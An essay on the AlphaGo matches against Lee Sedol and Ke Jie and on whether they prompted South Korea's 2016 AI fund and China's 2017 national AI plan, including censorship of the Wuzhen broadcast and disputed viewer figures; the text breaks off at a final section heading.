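# The AlphaGo shock in China, Japan and South Korea, 2016–2017

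## Go, AlphaGo and the matches in Seoul and Wuzhen

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 an improved version beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen, a town west of Shanghai. South Koreans called the effect of Lee's defeat the "AlphaGo shock". The phrase applies more loosely to the reaction in China and Japan, where Go also has a large following and professional players. By the end of July 2017 all three governments had published a national plan or strategy for artificial intelligence, and many writers have since linked these plans to the matches. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* applies the term "Sputnik moment" to all three countries and credits it to the AI researcher and investor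 Kai-Fu Lee. A Sputnik moment is an event that convinces a country it has fallen behind a rival in technology and must respond, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik convinced the United States in 1957.

### The game

Go (weiqi in Chinese, baduk in Korean, igo in Japanese) is a board game of Chinese origin, about 2,500 years old. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds an opponent's group removes it from the board. The player who controls the larger area at the end wins. Because Black moves first, White gets compensation points (7.5 in the Seoul match).

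Computers mastered simpler games by searching through the possible moves and replies and choosing the line that ended best. This method solved checkers, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by combining search with rules of thumb for judging positions. Go has far too many possibilities to search in full. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 branches, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A program that looks only a few moves ahead must still judge who stands better, and in Go that is hard to reduce to a formula. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, by the DeepMind researchers Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), identifies both obstacles.

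Go also arouses a good deal of national feeling. Sun (2017), in *The Alpha and Omega of Go*, recounts how Chinese scholars of the Tang dynasty counted it among their four accomplishments, with painting, calligraphy and the zither, and how Japan then dominated it for much of the twentieth century. When a Japanese delegation visited in 1960, Chinese players won two games out of 35. Chen Yi, then foreign minister and a keen player, had declared a year earlier that "when the country rises, Go develops". China took its revenge in the China–Japan Super Matches that began in 1984, in which Nie Weiping won 11 games in a row and set off a "Go fever" at home. Japan then had around 600 professionals and over 12 million amateurs, while China, with ten times the population, had about 100 professionals. By 2016 the leading players were Chinese and South Korean. South Korea had a Go television channel and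 tournaments named after Samsung and LG, and Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a national hero there.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's designers trained neural networks instead of writing down how to play well. Neural networks are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their outputs fit the examples they are shown. The designers then attached these networks to a search, following steps that Dean describes.

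DeepMind first trained a policy network, which assigns a probability to each possible next move from a given board position. It learned from about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online server. On its own, the network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted the copy to make the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. After more than a million such games, the copy beat Pachi 85% of the time.

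DeepMind then trained a value network to estimate who is winning. The self-trained policy played another 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict each game's winner from a single position partway through.

During a game, AlphaGo's search combined these parts. The imitation network proposed a limited number of plausible moves, the search followed them several turns deep, and the value network scored the resulting positions. A faster, cruder policy also played some of those positions out to the end of the game to give a second estimate. The search kept returning to lines that looked good or that it had barely explored, and AlphaGo then played the move it had visited most often.

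AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin, which confused spectators at both matches. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Moves that looked slack to professionals often gave away points that were not needed to win.

### Seoul, March 2016

Few expected Lee Sedol to lose. In October 2015 AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. But Fan was a 2-dan professional, and Lee held the highest rank, 9 dan. The Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer expected Lee to win and compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience. Hajin Lee, secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. Google DeepMind (2016) announced on 22 February that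 the match would consist of five games from 9 to 15 March, with a million dollars for the winner. Lee Sedol predicted then that he would win, and at one point he spoke of a landslide.

Lee lost the opening game on 9 March after attacking from the start. The most famous move of the match, move 37 of game two, came the next day. AlphaGo placed a stone where commentators almost unanimously said no human would, and Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer. DeepMind's engineers found that the network trained to imitate human players put the chance of a human making the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search had found a continuation good enough to outweigh that low estimate. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine calculating probabilities, but that this move had persuaded him it was creative.

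AlphaGo secured the match by winning game three on 12 March. Lee won game four on the 13th. Commentators thought he was behind when he wedged a stone into the centre on move 78, a move that Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered badly, though it still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. That estimate did not collapse until move 87, and AlphaGo then played a run of poor moves before resigning. The last game, on 15 March, was the closest. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes commentators going back and forth about who was ahead until Lee resigned after 280 moves.

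Ke Jie, then 18, had said before the match that Go would remain great even if Lee lost. After Lee lost, Ke posted, "Even though AlphaGo defeated Lee, it can't defeat me." According to Sun, his following on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, grew from 18,000 to 420,000 in less than a week.

### Master, and Wuzhen

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an account named Master played 60 online games against leading professionals, including Ke Jie, and won them all. Master was a new version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind rated three handicap stones stronger than the version that played in Seoul, a very large gap at that level. It often played the "3-3 point", deep in the corner, early in the game, when teachers discourage students from playing there. Ke wrote that after humans had spent thousands of years improving, the computer showed "that it's all wrong".

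Ke went to Wuzhen as the underdog. Sixth Tone reported that he had at first declined to play AlphaGo. Google, the Chinese Go association and the provincial sports bureau jointly hosted the Future of Go Summit from 23 to 27 May 2017, with $1.5 million for the winner. Gu Li, a former world number one and a friend of Ke, gave him a 10% chance of winning one game out of three. On the eve of the match, Ke promised to play with all his passion and said these would be his last games against AlphaGo, which he called "a cold machine".

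Ke opened the first game with Master's corner move, to see how the program would handle its own strategy. He lost by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but the game was less close than the score suggests because AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin. "It has become a god of Go," he told reporters. The second game was his best. An hour in, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, tweeted that by AlphaGo's evaluation Ke was playing perfectly, and later that he had pushed the program to its limit. Ke lost ground as the clock ran down, and resigned. He said afterwards that he had felt his heart thumping. AlphaGo also beat a team of five top Chinese players on 26 May. In Ke's final game, Nie Weiping arrived to commentate, looked at the board after 38 moves and announced that AlphaGo, playing Black, had already won. Ke left the stage for nearly twenty minutes,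 and word spread through the hall that he was weeping.

DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition. Ke said the program could see the whole universe while he saw "a small pond", and that he would go back to fishing in it. Two days later he beat a South Korean opponent and wrote that playing humans was relaxing. Lin Jianchao, vice-president of the Chinese Go association, said the game was an experiment for Google, "a warm-up", but a career and a heritage for the players. Jianlun Qian, who coaches preschool children in Wuzhen, had felt a crisis coming after Lee's defeat. He told MIT Technology Review that he no longer cared about the results and was thinking about how to use AI in teaching (*China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*).

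### The ban on live coverage

Few people in China saw these games live. China Digital Times, a website that tracks censorship, published a leaked instruction that banned websites from streaming the match live. According to the wording reproduced by International Business Times, websites also had to withdraw any streams they had announced, and the match could not be broadcast live "in any form and without exception". The ban also covered photographs, text commentary and personal social media accounts.

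Quartz could not establish who had issued the instruction, but three Chinese journalists told it that the authorities had ordered their organisations, by word of mouth, not to cover the event live. One publication was not to mention Google at all, while another could name the company but not write about its products. A video editor at a Shanghai streaming company said the company had already sent a crew to Wuzhen when the ban arrived on 19 May, four days before the first game, and called the crew back that day. Google streamed the whole event on YouTube, which China blocks.

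News of the result still reached the public. McDonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, found brief reports of the first game in Chinese newspapers and on websites, none of them naming Google, and nothing on television. Two days later Fortune (2017) described the match as widely reported in local media and on social networks. Determined fans followed it on sites such as Bilibili, which copied each move onto their own diagrams without showing the players. Many were furious. Martin (2017), in *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again*, quotes one Weibo user who wrote, "I just lost my chance to witness such a historic moment," and another who could not see why a game held in China could not be shown there.

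China had not blocked live coverage of the Seoul match, fourteen months before Wuzhen. The internet companies Tencent and LeTV streamed the opening game with commentary by Gu Li and Ke Jie. Haikara, writing for the University of Toronto, mentions live television coverage in China, South Korea and Japan.

The usual explanation for the change, which Chinese users also discussed, is Google's quarrel with Beijing. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking, and its logos were plainly visible in the Wuzhen broadcast. This explanation fits the orders about naming the company and its products, which would be odd if the only worry were a lost game. But the quarrel was already six years old when the Seoul match streamed freely. By May 2017, the human player expected to lose was Chinese. Sixth Tone hinted at national embarrassment when it wrote that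 AlphaGo's reputation had "apparently preceded" it, as the state broadcaster and the video site Youku stayed away. However, censors let the press report Ke's defeat. Unlike the Seoul match, Wuzhen was also a Google event on Chinese soil, with Chinese officials and the Google executive Eric Schmidt in the audience, at a time when the company was looking to "woo Beijing" (Fortune, 2017). The Chinese government might well have been willing to host Google but not to publicize it.

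The official motive is unknown. Censorship orders in China are secret, and the State Council Information Office did not answer Quartz's query.

### How many people watched

The audience figures from March 2016 are well below the 280 million often cited in accounts of AlphaGo's effect on China. The Jakarta Post (2016) reported Google's estimate that 60 million people in China watched the first game. After the match, Google reported "tens of millions" of Chinese viewers and 200 million page views for the match's hashtag on Weibo, a measure of clicks rather than people.

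The larger number can be traced no further back than Sun's article of July 2017, which gives "280 million live viewers" for move 37 without citing a source or mentioning China, and puts the move in the wrong game. Kai-Fu Lee, in an excerpt from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, changed this to more than 280 million *Chinese* viewers of the five games, also without a source. *Divided We Fail*, a later Wired article carried by Magzter, repeats the figure, with 280 million people in China watching AlphaGo win. Somebody may have added up the games, since five audiences of 60 million come to 300 million, but that total would count a viewer of all five games five times. As a number of separate people, 280 million would equal nearly four in ten of China's 730 million internet users. Of the two figures, only Google's 60 million for one game has a known origin.

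### What would show that the matches mattered

A national AI plan published after an AlphaGo match may not have been a response to it, since governments in 2016 had plenty of other reasons to take an interest in AI. *Divided We Fail* quotes Terah Lyons, an adviser in Barack Obama's White House, whose team cheered AlphaGo's win: "The next day the rest of the White House forgot about it." The United States still published a national AI research plan that October.

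To judge the matches' effect in each country, we need to know what AI programmes, budgets and institutions existed before March 2016, what the government did afterwards and how soon, and who attributes those actions to the matches. How reliable that claim is depends on who makes it. An official who helped draft a plan knows things that a commentator writing two years later does not, but officials also have an interest in linking their budgets to a memorable event.

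AlphaGo could have influenced government AI plans in three ways. It was a *cause* if the plans would not have been made without it, or not for years. It was an *accelerant* if it sped up or enlarged plans already under way. It was a *justification* if officials cited it in support of decisions they had already made. An accelerant and a justification can look alike, because in both cases the work began before the match and officials mentioned Go in their speeches. Telling them apart requires evidence of something that changed after the match, such as a deadline, a sum of money or a programme's rank among the government's priorities. On timing alone, the case for a cause is strongest in South Korea, where the government announced a large AI fund within days of Lee's last game.

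## South Korea: public alarm and a trillion-won promise

The South Korean government announced its AI fund on 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game. By then the newspapers had moved on from Go to the state of South Korean industry.

### Gloom, software and jobs

Jeong Ahram, the lead Go correspondent of the daily JoongAng Ilbo, told New Scientist that week, "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol." The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* (2017) repeats her remark, along with a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of artificial intelligence.

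Her own newspaper's editorial of 16 March, published in English by the Korea JoongAng Daily as *The AlphaGo shock*, was mostly about the economy. The editors argued that South Korea lagged because it had built its industry around hardware, especially memory chips, while officials and companies dismissed software and restricted computer game makers. They expected AI to help or replace people in other fields sooner than most readers thought. They wrote that the defeat could be "an opportunity to turn the tide", and called for a long-term national plan, a change in the law to speed up research investment, and lessons for young people about what was coming.

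Figures supported the worry about falling behind. As the match was ending, the technology newspaper ETNews published *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, which gives an estimate from the state agency for information technology research that South Korea trailed the advanced countries in AI by 2.6 years. The government calculated that the country had 3.2% of the world AI market, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*.

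The fear for jobs came just after unemployment among people aged 15 to 29 had jumped from 9.5% in January to a record 12.5% in February. Before the last game, the trade ministry was worried enough about the public mood to propose a committee on AI ethics and job insecurity. In 2017, Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* reported a survey in which nearly nine in ten South Koreans expected the job market to shrink and 76% feared technological change would threaten their own jobs. The question was about the "fourth industrial revolution", which politicians and companies had by then been promoting for more than a year, so the answers are weak evidence of how people felt about AlphaGo in particular.

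### Twenty-two interviews

*Us vs. Them* (2017), a small study by Oh and colleagues, is a better guide to what people made of the match itself. They interviewed 22 people about following the match, and examined the assumptions about AI behind their answers and how their views changed as they watched. They presented the study at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

The participants talked about AlphaGo, without quite meaning to, as an "other", a being comparable to a human. They also feared it might one day return as a threat to human existence. The researchers call this relationship confrontational and suggest that designers will have to consider how people interact with algorithms as well as with screens and buttons.

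The twenty-two interviews show that some people thought this way, but not how many. They also cannot separate the effect of AlphaGo from the effect of the match format, in which a human faces an opponent and the audience is expected to pick a side. But people outside the study had the same habit. The JoongAng Ilbo's editors, in making a case about industrial policy, described AlphaGo as provoking Lee at some moments and retreating at others, and found its style reminiscent of Lee's own.

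### What Park announced

President Park Geun-hye met officials and AI experts at the presidential office on 17 March. Yonhap's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* (2016) calls the meeting "hastily-arranged". The same day, the government said it would spend 1 trillion won (then about $840 million) on the AI industry by 2020. Park also announced that she would chair a new strategic council of about 20 officials and outside experts to make the country's research spending more productive.

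Most later accounts repeat a phrase from her speech. According to Nature's report, excerpted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, she called Korean society "ironically lucky" and said that, thanks to the AlphaGo shock, "we have learned the importance of AI before ...".

Only part of the trillion won was new money. The government had already budgeted 138.8 billion won for 2016, the first of the five years. That left 861.2 billion won for the other four, or about 215 billion a year, 55% more than in 2016. Keeping spending at the 2016 level would have cost 694 billion won over the five years, so the announcement added roughly 306 billion, a little under a third of the total.

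IndiaAI's *south korea* notes that the trillion won included 80 billion won previously allotted over five years to two state projects, Exobrain and Deep View. Exobrain was meant to compete with IBM's question-answering system Watson, and Deep View worked on computer vision.

A larger figure of 3.5 trillion won also circulated. It included the government's 1 trillion won and another 2.5 trillion that officials hoped private companies would invest in response, but nobody had committed that money.

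### An institute for the conglomerates

The most visible item in the package was a new AI research institute, which officials wanted to be a "pivot" for the country's work in the field. Six companies agreed to back it: Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT, and Naver, which runs the leading web portal. Futurism reported that each planned to contribute about 3 billion won. The total, about 18 billion won, was less than 1% of the private investment the government hoped for. The companies were to set up the institute, and the government would then fund its main research projects.

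The institute was already planned when Park announced it on 17 March. Gizmodo, citing Nature, reported that it was in the works and that AlphaGo's victory "sped things up considerably". An ETNews article published before the announcement, but after Lee had lost the match, partly supports this. It reported that the science ministry intended to help private organisations open an "Intelligence Information Technology Research Institute" in the first half of 2016, with flagship research projects and a plan for an "intelligence information society" to follow. It also reported that the ministry had decided to speed up this work, so the article doesn't establish how far the ministry had got by 8 March, the day before the first game.

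Researchers were less pleased than the companies. An anonymous professor of machine learning was "very sorry" to see so much money going mostly to industry instead of universities, and told Nature that companies would get some useful products out of it but were "basically not interested in the research itself". Lee Min-hwa, a professor at KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, told ETNews that large government-led development projects would matter less than open-source work and looser rules on data and cloud computing.

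In May 2016 the institute still looked like a large undertaking. Wisconsin's economic development agency told the state's exporters that the institute would open in Pangyo, a technology park south of Seoul (WEDC, 2016). The insurer Hanwha Life had joined as a seventh backer, and the government would contribute $150 million over three years for flagship projects, more than a sixth of the trillion won. The institute would build software for what its planners called linguistic, visual, spatial, emotional and creative intelligence.

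The institute appears to survive as the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), which dates from 2016. Its head in April 2019 was Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor at KAIST who had previously run a software policy institute, according to the title page of Kim's slides *The Role of the Software Policy Institute in the Age of AI* (2019). The company database BounceWatch, in its entry *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, describes it as a startup with 14 employees that works on AI for finance and on talking characters. If that is the same body, as the name and founding date suggest, South Korea's "pivot" for AI research ended up smaller than many university departments.

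### A slogan that outlived its president

The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" was much more successful. According to Korea Exposé, it grew out of Industry 4.0, a German government policy for automated factories, and spread after Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, took it up at the forum's Davos meeting in early 2016. Schwab argued that AI, robotics and the life sciences were merging into a change as large as the arrival of electronics and the internet. South Korean officials therefore had the slogan about two months before the AlphaGo match, which gave them a widely seen example of it.

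For 2017, Park's government planned to train 6,500 specialists in the new industries, and it put 20.2 billion won into joint AI projects with companies. In December 2016 it adopted the broader plan that the science ministry had discussed in March, under the title *Mid- to Long-Term Master Plan in Preparation for the Intelligent Information Society*. The plan applied to the whole government and covered employment, education and welfare as well as technology. Parliament impeached Park that month over a corruption scandal, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017.

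Moon Jae-in, who won the election that followed, came from the opposing party but kept the slogan. He promised a Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee during the campaign and set it up later that year. His rival Ahn Cheol-soo, who had made his fortune in software, attacked the idea as control from above. Im Il, a professor of information systems at Yonsei University, told Korea Exposé that candidates were using the term to present themselves as economic experts, and he doubted they had policies to go with it. In a survey by the Hyundai Research Institute, 90% of firms knew little or nothing about the fourth industrial revolution, and around 70% were not preparing for it.

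In May 2018 Moon's science ministry announced 2.2 trillion won for AI by 2022, more than twice Park's sum. OpenGov Asia describes the funding as part of the ministry's approach to the fourth industrial revolution, intended to bring South Korea level with its neighbours and make it less dependent on foreign technology. By then China had published its own national plan, so the ministry no longer needed the Go match to justify its spending. Later plans superseded the December 2016 plan rather than cancelling it. KISDI's *KOREA National AI Strategy* (2023), a set of slides from a government think tank, says that the country has produced new AI policies every year since 2016.

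### Cause, accelerant or justification?

Several later accounts treat the match as the beginning of South Korean AI policy. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, opens with Lee's defeat, Park's remark and the trillion-won promise. Intralink's *Korean Artificial Intelligence*, a market report for the British government, describes South Korean officials "scrambling" to set up institutes and outline a strategy. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post that investing in AI became a popular government catchphrase after the match, and that "before then they didn't pay much attention to it".

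He was probably right about the attention, but on the evidence here, AlphaGo did not cause South Korea's AI programme. The government had already budgeted 138.8 billion won for the year, was running Exobrain and Deep View, and was reportedly preparing an institute. It seems unlikely that the country would have gone for years without an AI programme if Lee had won, since Samsung and Naver could lobby for one and the Davos slogan was already in circulation.

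The alarm over AlphaGo may have been only a justification for the science council. The council's job was to improve research spending of every kind, a problem that had little to do with Go, and the alarm made that week a good time to announce it. CSET's account also relies on statements by Park, who had a budget to promote.

There are signs, though, that the match did affect the AI money and the institute. The president called experts together at short notice, and the science ministry decided to speed up work it already had in hand. On 14 March, with one game still to play, the trade ministry said it would raise its yearly research funding for robots, drones and self-driving cars from 13 billion to 20 billion won. That is an increase of about half, close to the 55% in Park's announcement three days later. Ministries sometimes have such increases already planned, and the case would be much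 weaker if an earlier draft of the budget contained the same numbers. Without such a draft, the match is best described as an accelerant that made an existing programme larger and brought it forward, probably by months. It had much less effect on whether the money was well spent, as the fate of the institute suggests.

### Ten years later

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019. In August 2026, when he was a specially appointed professor at the science university UNIST, he told the Financial News, a Seoul daily, that he was in a sense the first person to lose his job to AI. He laughed as he said it, according to Yeon (2026) in *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*, but gave a serious explanation. He had learned Go as an art in which there should be no correct answer, and after AlphaGo players were studying from what amounted to an answer sheet. He had hoped to advance the game and inspire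 others by showing them a way forward. He said the work had lost its meaning because a player who has to understand and follow a machine can't do that.

Lee Sedol says he would "of course" play the match again. He considers it a great honour to have been the first to face AlphaGo, but regrets knowing so little about AI and preparing so badly. He had expected AI to change people's lives enormously, though not in the form it took.

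*After AlphaGo, AI Advances* (Jang, 2026) reports that Lee told a conference in September that Go had shown how quickly human ability rises when people study AI. He called the difference between himself and Shin Jinseo, the South Korean who now tops the world rankings, one of "heaven and earth". In a July lecture, he said that AI had also widened the gap between the best players and the rest, because the best make better use of it (Seoul Shinmun, *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match*, 2026).

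In October the state broadcaster KBS began a five-part series called *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he tries work that machines can't yet do. His jobs include washing the windows of high-rises and delivering yogurt drinks door to door (Lee Yoon-seo, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*, The Korea Herald, 2026). At the launch, Lee Se-dol said, "I think I'm still in the process of looking for something to replace Go" (*Lee Sedol — 43-Year-Old 'Unemployed' Go Legend Hands Out Business Cards*, The Korea Daily, 2026).

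In July 2026, Shin played KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in a best-of-three series in Seoul. He took Black and began with two stones already on the board, a head start worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin was unsettled by an unexpected opening in the first game, on 17 July, and resigned after 245 moves. In the national daily Segye Ilbo, Lee Bok-jin (2026), in *Ten Years after Lee Sedol*, wrote that the best human had again failed to overcome AI. Shin had hoped to win all three games and now thought that even one would be difficult. On 19 July he won by four and a half points, though for part of the middle game he believed he was losing. On 21 July he avoided fighting, built up territory quietly and won by eleven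 and a half. The computer estimate of his chances never fell below 99% in that game, according to Lee Geon (2026), in *'A Human Beat AI'*, who calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo twice in a row in official two-stone games.

By 2026, the Segye Ilbo had become more hopeful. In *Shin's Move Goes Beyond AI*, Kwon (2026) saw hope for "human intelligence" ten years after the AlphaGo shock, under a headline that plays on the player's name and the Korean word for "god". That reading is generous, because Shin Jinseo started his games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage. If the advantage was worth 17 points, KataGo won back about twelve of them in the second game and five or six in the third. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News was less enthusiastic in *South Korean Player Shin Jinseo Defeats KataGo* (2026), written after the second game. It pointed out that top players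 now have to avoid fights with the program to keep the lead they are given, and that Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had played AlphaGo without a handicap.

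## China: did AlphaGo lead to the 2017 national AI plan?

China published its national AI plan on 20 July 2017, sixteen months after Lee Sedol lost in Seoul and less than two months after Ke Jie lost in Wuzhen. By then the Chinese government had acquired other reasons to act, although Western writers have often presented the plan as its response to AlphaGo. The connection is easy to see in South Korea, where the president promised money two days after Lee's last game.

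### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, dated its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan 8 July. The goals, as they appear in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), run to 2030:

| Year | Goal for China | Core AI industry (renminbi) | Related industries (renminbi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
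| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

The renminbi figures are targets for gross output, which counts sales to other businesses as well as to final customers. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) converts the 2030 target for the core industry to about $150 billion and cites a market research firm's estimate that China's AI industry would produce about 15 billion renminbi in 2017. On that estimate, the government wanted tenfold growth in three years.

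To meet the plan's goals, the government promised to pay for basic research, set up AI degrees and institutes, recruit scientists from abroad and encourage Chinese companies to buy foreign ones. It also promised ethical standards and regulations, the first of them by 2020. The drafters admitted that China was behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The plan extended to the armed forces and the police. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis by the plan's translators, explains that civilian and military researchers were to share their results so that the army could use AI in command decisions, simulated warfare and equipment. For public security, the drafters wanted systems to give early warning of unrest and detect changes in the mood of groups. They called AI's role in keeping society stable "irreplaceable". The police were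 already using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents.

Much of this built on existing funds and company projects. Singer and Sheehan (2025) point out in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the Chinese state had been setting up venture capital funds since 2005, and that the plan steered this money towards AI. In November 2017 the science ministry named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the speech recognition company iFlytek as a "national team" and gave each a field to lead. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), all four were already working in their assigned fields, such as self-driving cars for Baidu.

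Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, also rejected the comparison with the American Moon programme that talk of Sputnik suggests. Landing someone on the Moon was a simple, clear objective, whereas he thought the Chinese plan was closer to a Santa's list, with little about how to achieve its aims apart from spending money.

### How the "Sputnik moment" spread

The claim that AlphaGo prompted the plan rests largely on two professors who had advised the government. Paul Mozur (2017) interviewed them for a July article in The New York Times on China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, but did not name them. In Ding's account of the article, the professors called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Quartz summarised the same interviews more mildly, writing that AlphaGo's victories had played a role in the government's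 ambitions.

The professors were in a position to know, but they were anonymous, worked in a field that stood to gain from the plan, and were two advisers among many. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said at a briefing on 21 July that several hundred experts had helped research and draft the plan (State Council Information Office (2017) transcript).

Four days after the plan came out, Clark (2017) repeated the professors' phrase without attribution, writing in *Import AI Issue 52*, a newsletter for AI researchers, that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment". He claimed only that it had "helped provoke" the strategy, however. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) credited the Times. In August, an article on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) cited the professors as reporting that the games had "galvanized" Chinese politicians. All three accounts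 rest on the same two interviews, so they don't corroborate each other.

Kai-Fu Lee brought the phrase "Sputnik moment" to a much larger audience in *AI Superpowers* in 2018. He wrote from his experience in Beijing, where he ran a venture capital fund and had a stake in the AI boom he was describing. He qualified the comparison more than many who quote him do. He wrote that the excitement after Seoul "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik" and that it had taken hold in the "technology community". He noted that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, but did not say that the defeat had caused it. The Asia Society's introduction to an extract from the book left out these qualifications and described the Ke Jie match as the incident that "catalyzed Beijing's feverish rush". The media scholar Gabriele de Seta, who quotes Lee's qualification, chose the term "quasi-Sputnik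 moment".

Kai-Fu Lee's evidence for the plan's effect is also weaker than it looks. He wrote that investors had "already responded" to the government's call by 2017, when Chinese startups received 48% of the world's AI venture funding. That figure covers the whole year, but the government did not publish the plan until late July.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave the most dramatic version. In 2020 they wrote in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* that China's engagement with AI began with Xi Jinping's "personal reaction" to the defeat of the world Go champion. They credited this to Kai-Fu Lee's book, but its passage on the Sputnik moment describes investors, entrepreneurs and government officials, and never mentions Xi. Their footnote to the claim instead cites Ding's testimony to a US congressional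 commission, for the targets in the plan. Their essay also dates Lee Sedol's defeat to both 2016 and 2017.

Li Meng told the briefing that Xi had issued several instructions on AI, urging officials to seize the lead in the field. But Li did not link those instructions to Go, and the story of Xi's personal reaction to the matches has no known basis.

### Sixteen months of policy

The writers who use the label don't agree on which match was the Sputnik. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s artificial intelligence strategy poses credible threat* chose Seoul, while the Asia Society chose Wuzhen. The dates favour Seoul:

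| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | The State Council issues Made in China 2025, an industrial policy that includes robotics |
| July 2015 | The State Council issues Internet Plus, a policy for connecting other industries to the internet, with AI among its aims |
| March 2016 | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul** |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | Senior scientists propose a major national AI programme |
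| September 2016 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering sets up an expert committee for "AI 2.0" |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes a state megaproject |
| March 2017 | The premier includes AI in his annual work report for the first time |
| May 2017 | **AlphaGo beats Ke Jie in Wuzhen** |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national AI plan |

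Ke Jie lost his last game on 27 May, exactly six weeks before the date on the plan. That is very little time for several hundred experts and a group of rival ministries to agree on anything, and they had in fact started long before. On 29 May, Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* summarised another New York Times article, in which two professors said they had already advised the government on a coming multibillion-dollar AI programme. Ke's defeat may have made the plan easier to publicise, but it cannot have started the work. (Ding puts the Wuzhen match in May 2016, a year too early, which would have left Beijing plenty of time to respond to it.)

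The Seoul match is harder to rule out as a cause of the three-year plan of May 2016, which appeared about ten weeks after Lee Sedol's last game. According to China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016), four agencies drew up the plan together, aiming for shared AI platforms and breakthroughs in core technology by 2018. But the plan carried out a policy from the previous summer, and ten weeks would have been little time for four agencies to write it from scratch.

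AI 2.0 matters more, because it led directly to the 2017 plan. Li Meng traced the plan to July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and other academicians (members of China's national academies) proposed a major AI programme. He said the leadership quickly accepted the idea and ordered both a national plan and a megaproject. Experts met at the Academy of Engineering on 1 September to begin the detailed work. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports that the science ministry had asked the academy for a strategy that would support leadership in AI by 2030. The experts planned to cover big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, human-machine hybrids and unmanned systems. The 2017 plan's goals for 2020 include the same five fields under slightly different names. The government therefore had its target year and most of its research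 agenda almost nine months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo.

It is unclear when the academicians began working on their proposal, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. The earliest date in Li's account is July 2016. AlphaGo may have given them the idea if they started after Lee Sedol's defeat, but if they started in 2015, it can only have helped them win support for the proposal.

Pan Yunhe, an academician who later chaired the plan's advisory committee, made the case for the programme in the academy's journal. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) counts the victory in Seoul among the breakthroughs that had raised expectations of AI, and uses AlphaGo as an example of turning large amounts of data into knowledge. But Pan attributes the new stage of AI mainly to the spread of sensors, phones and data, and to demand from cities, factories and hospitals. In his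 view, such conditions always drive AI more strongly than research does. He also describes the academy's earlier work on smart cities, big data and manufacturing. The paper shows that he could justify the programme without AlphaGo, but not how much AlphaGo mattered to him, because a scientist asking for public money might prefer to cite these reasons rather than a Go match.

### Newspapers, scientists and soldiers

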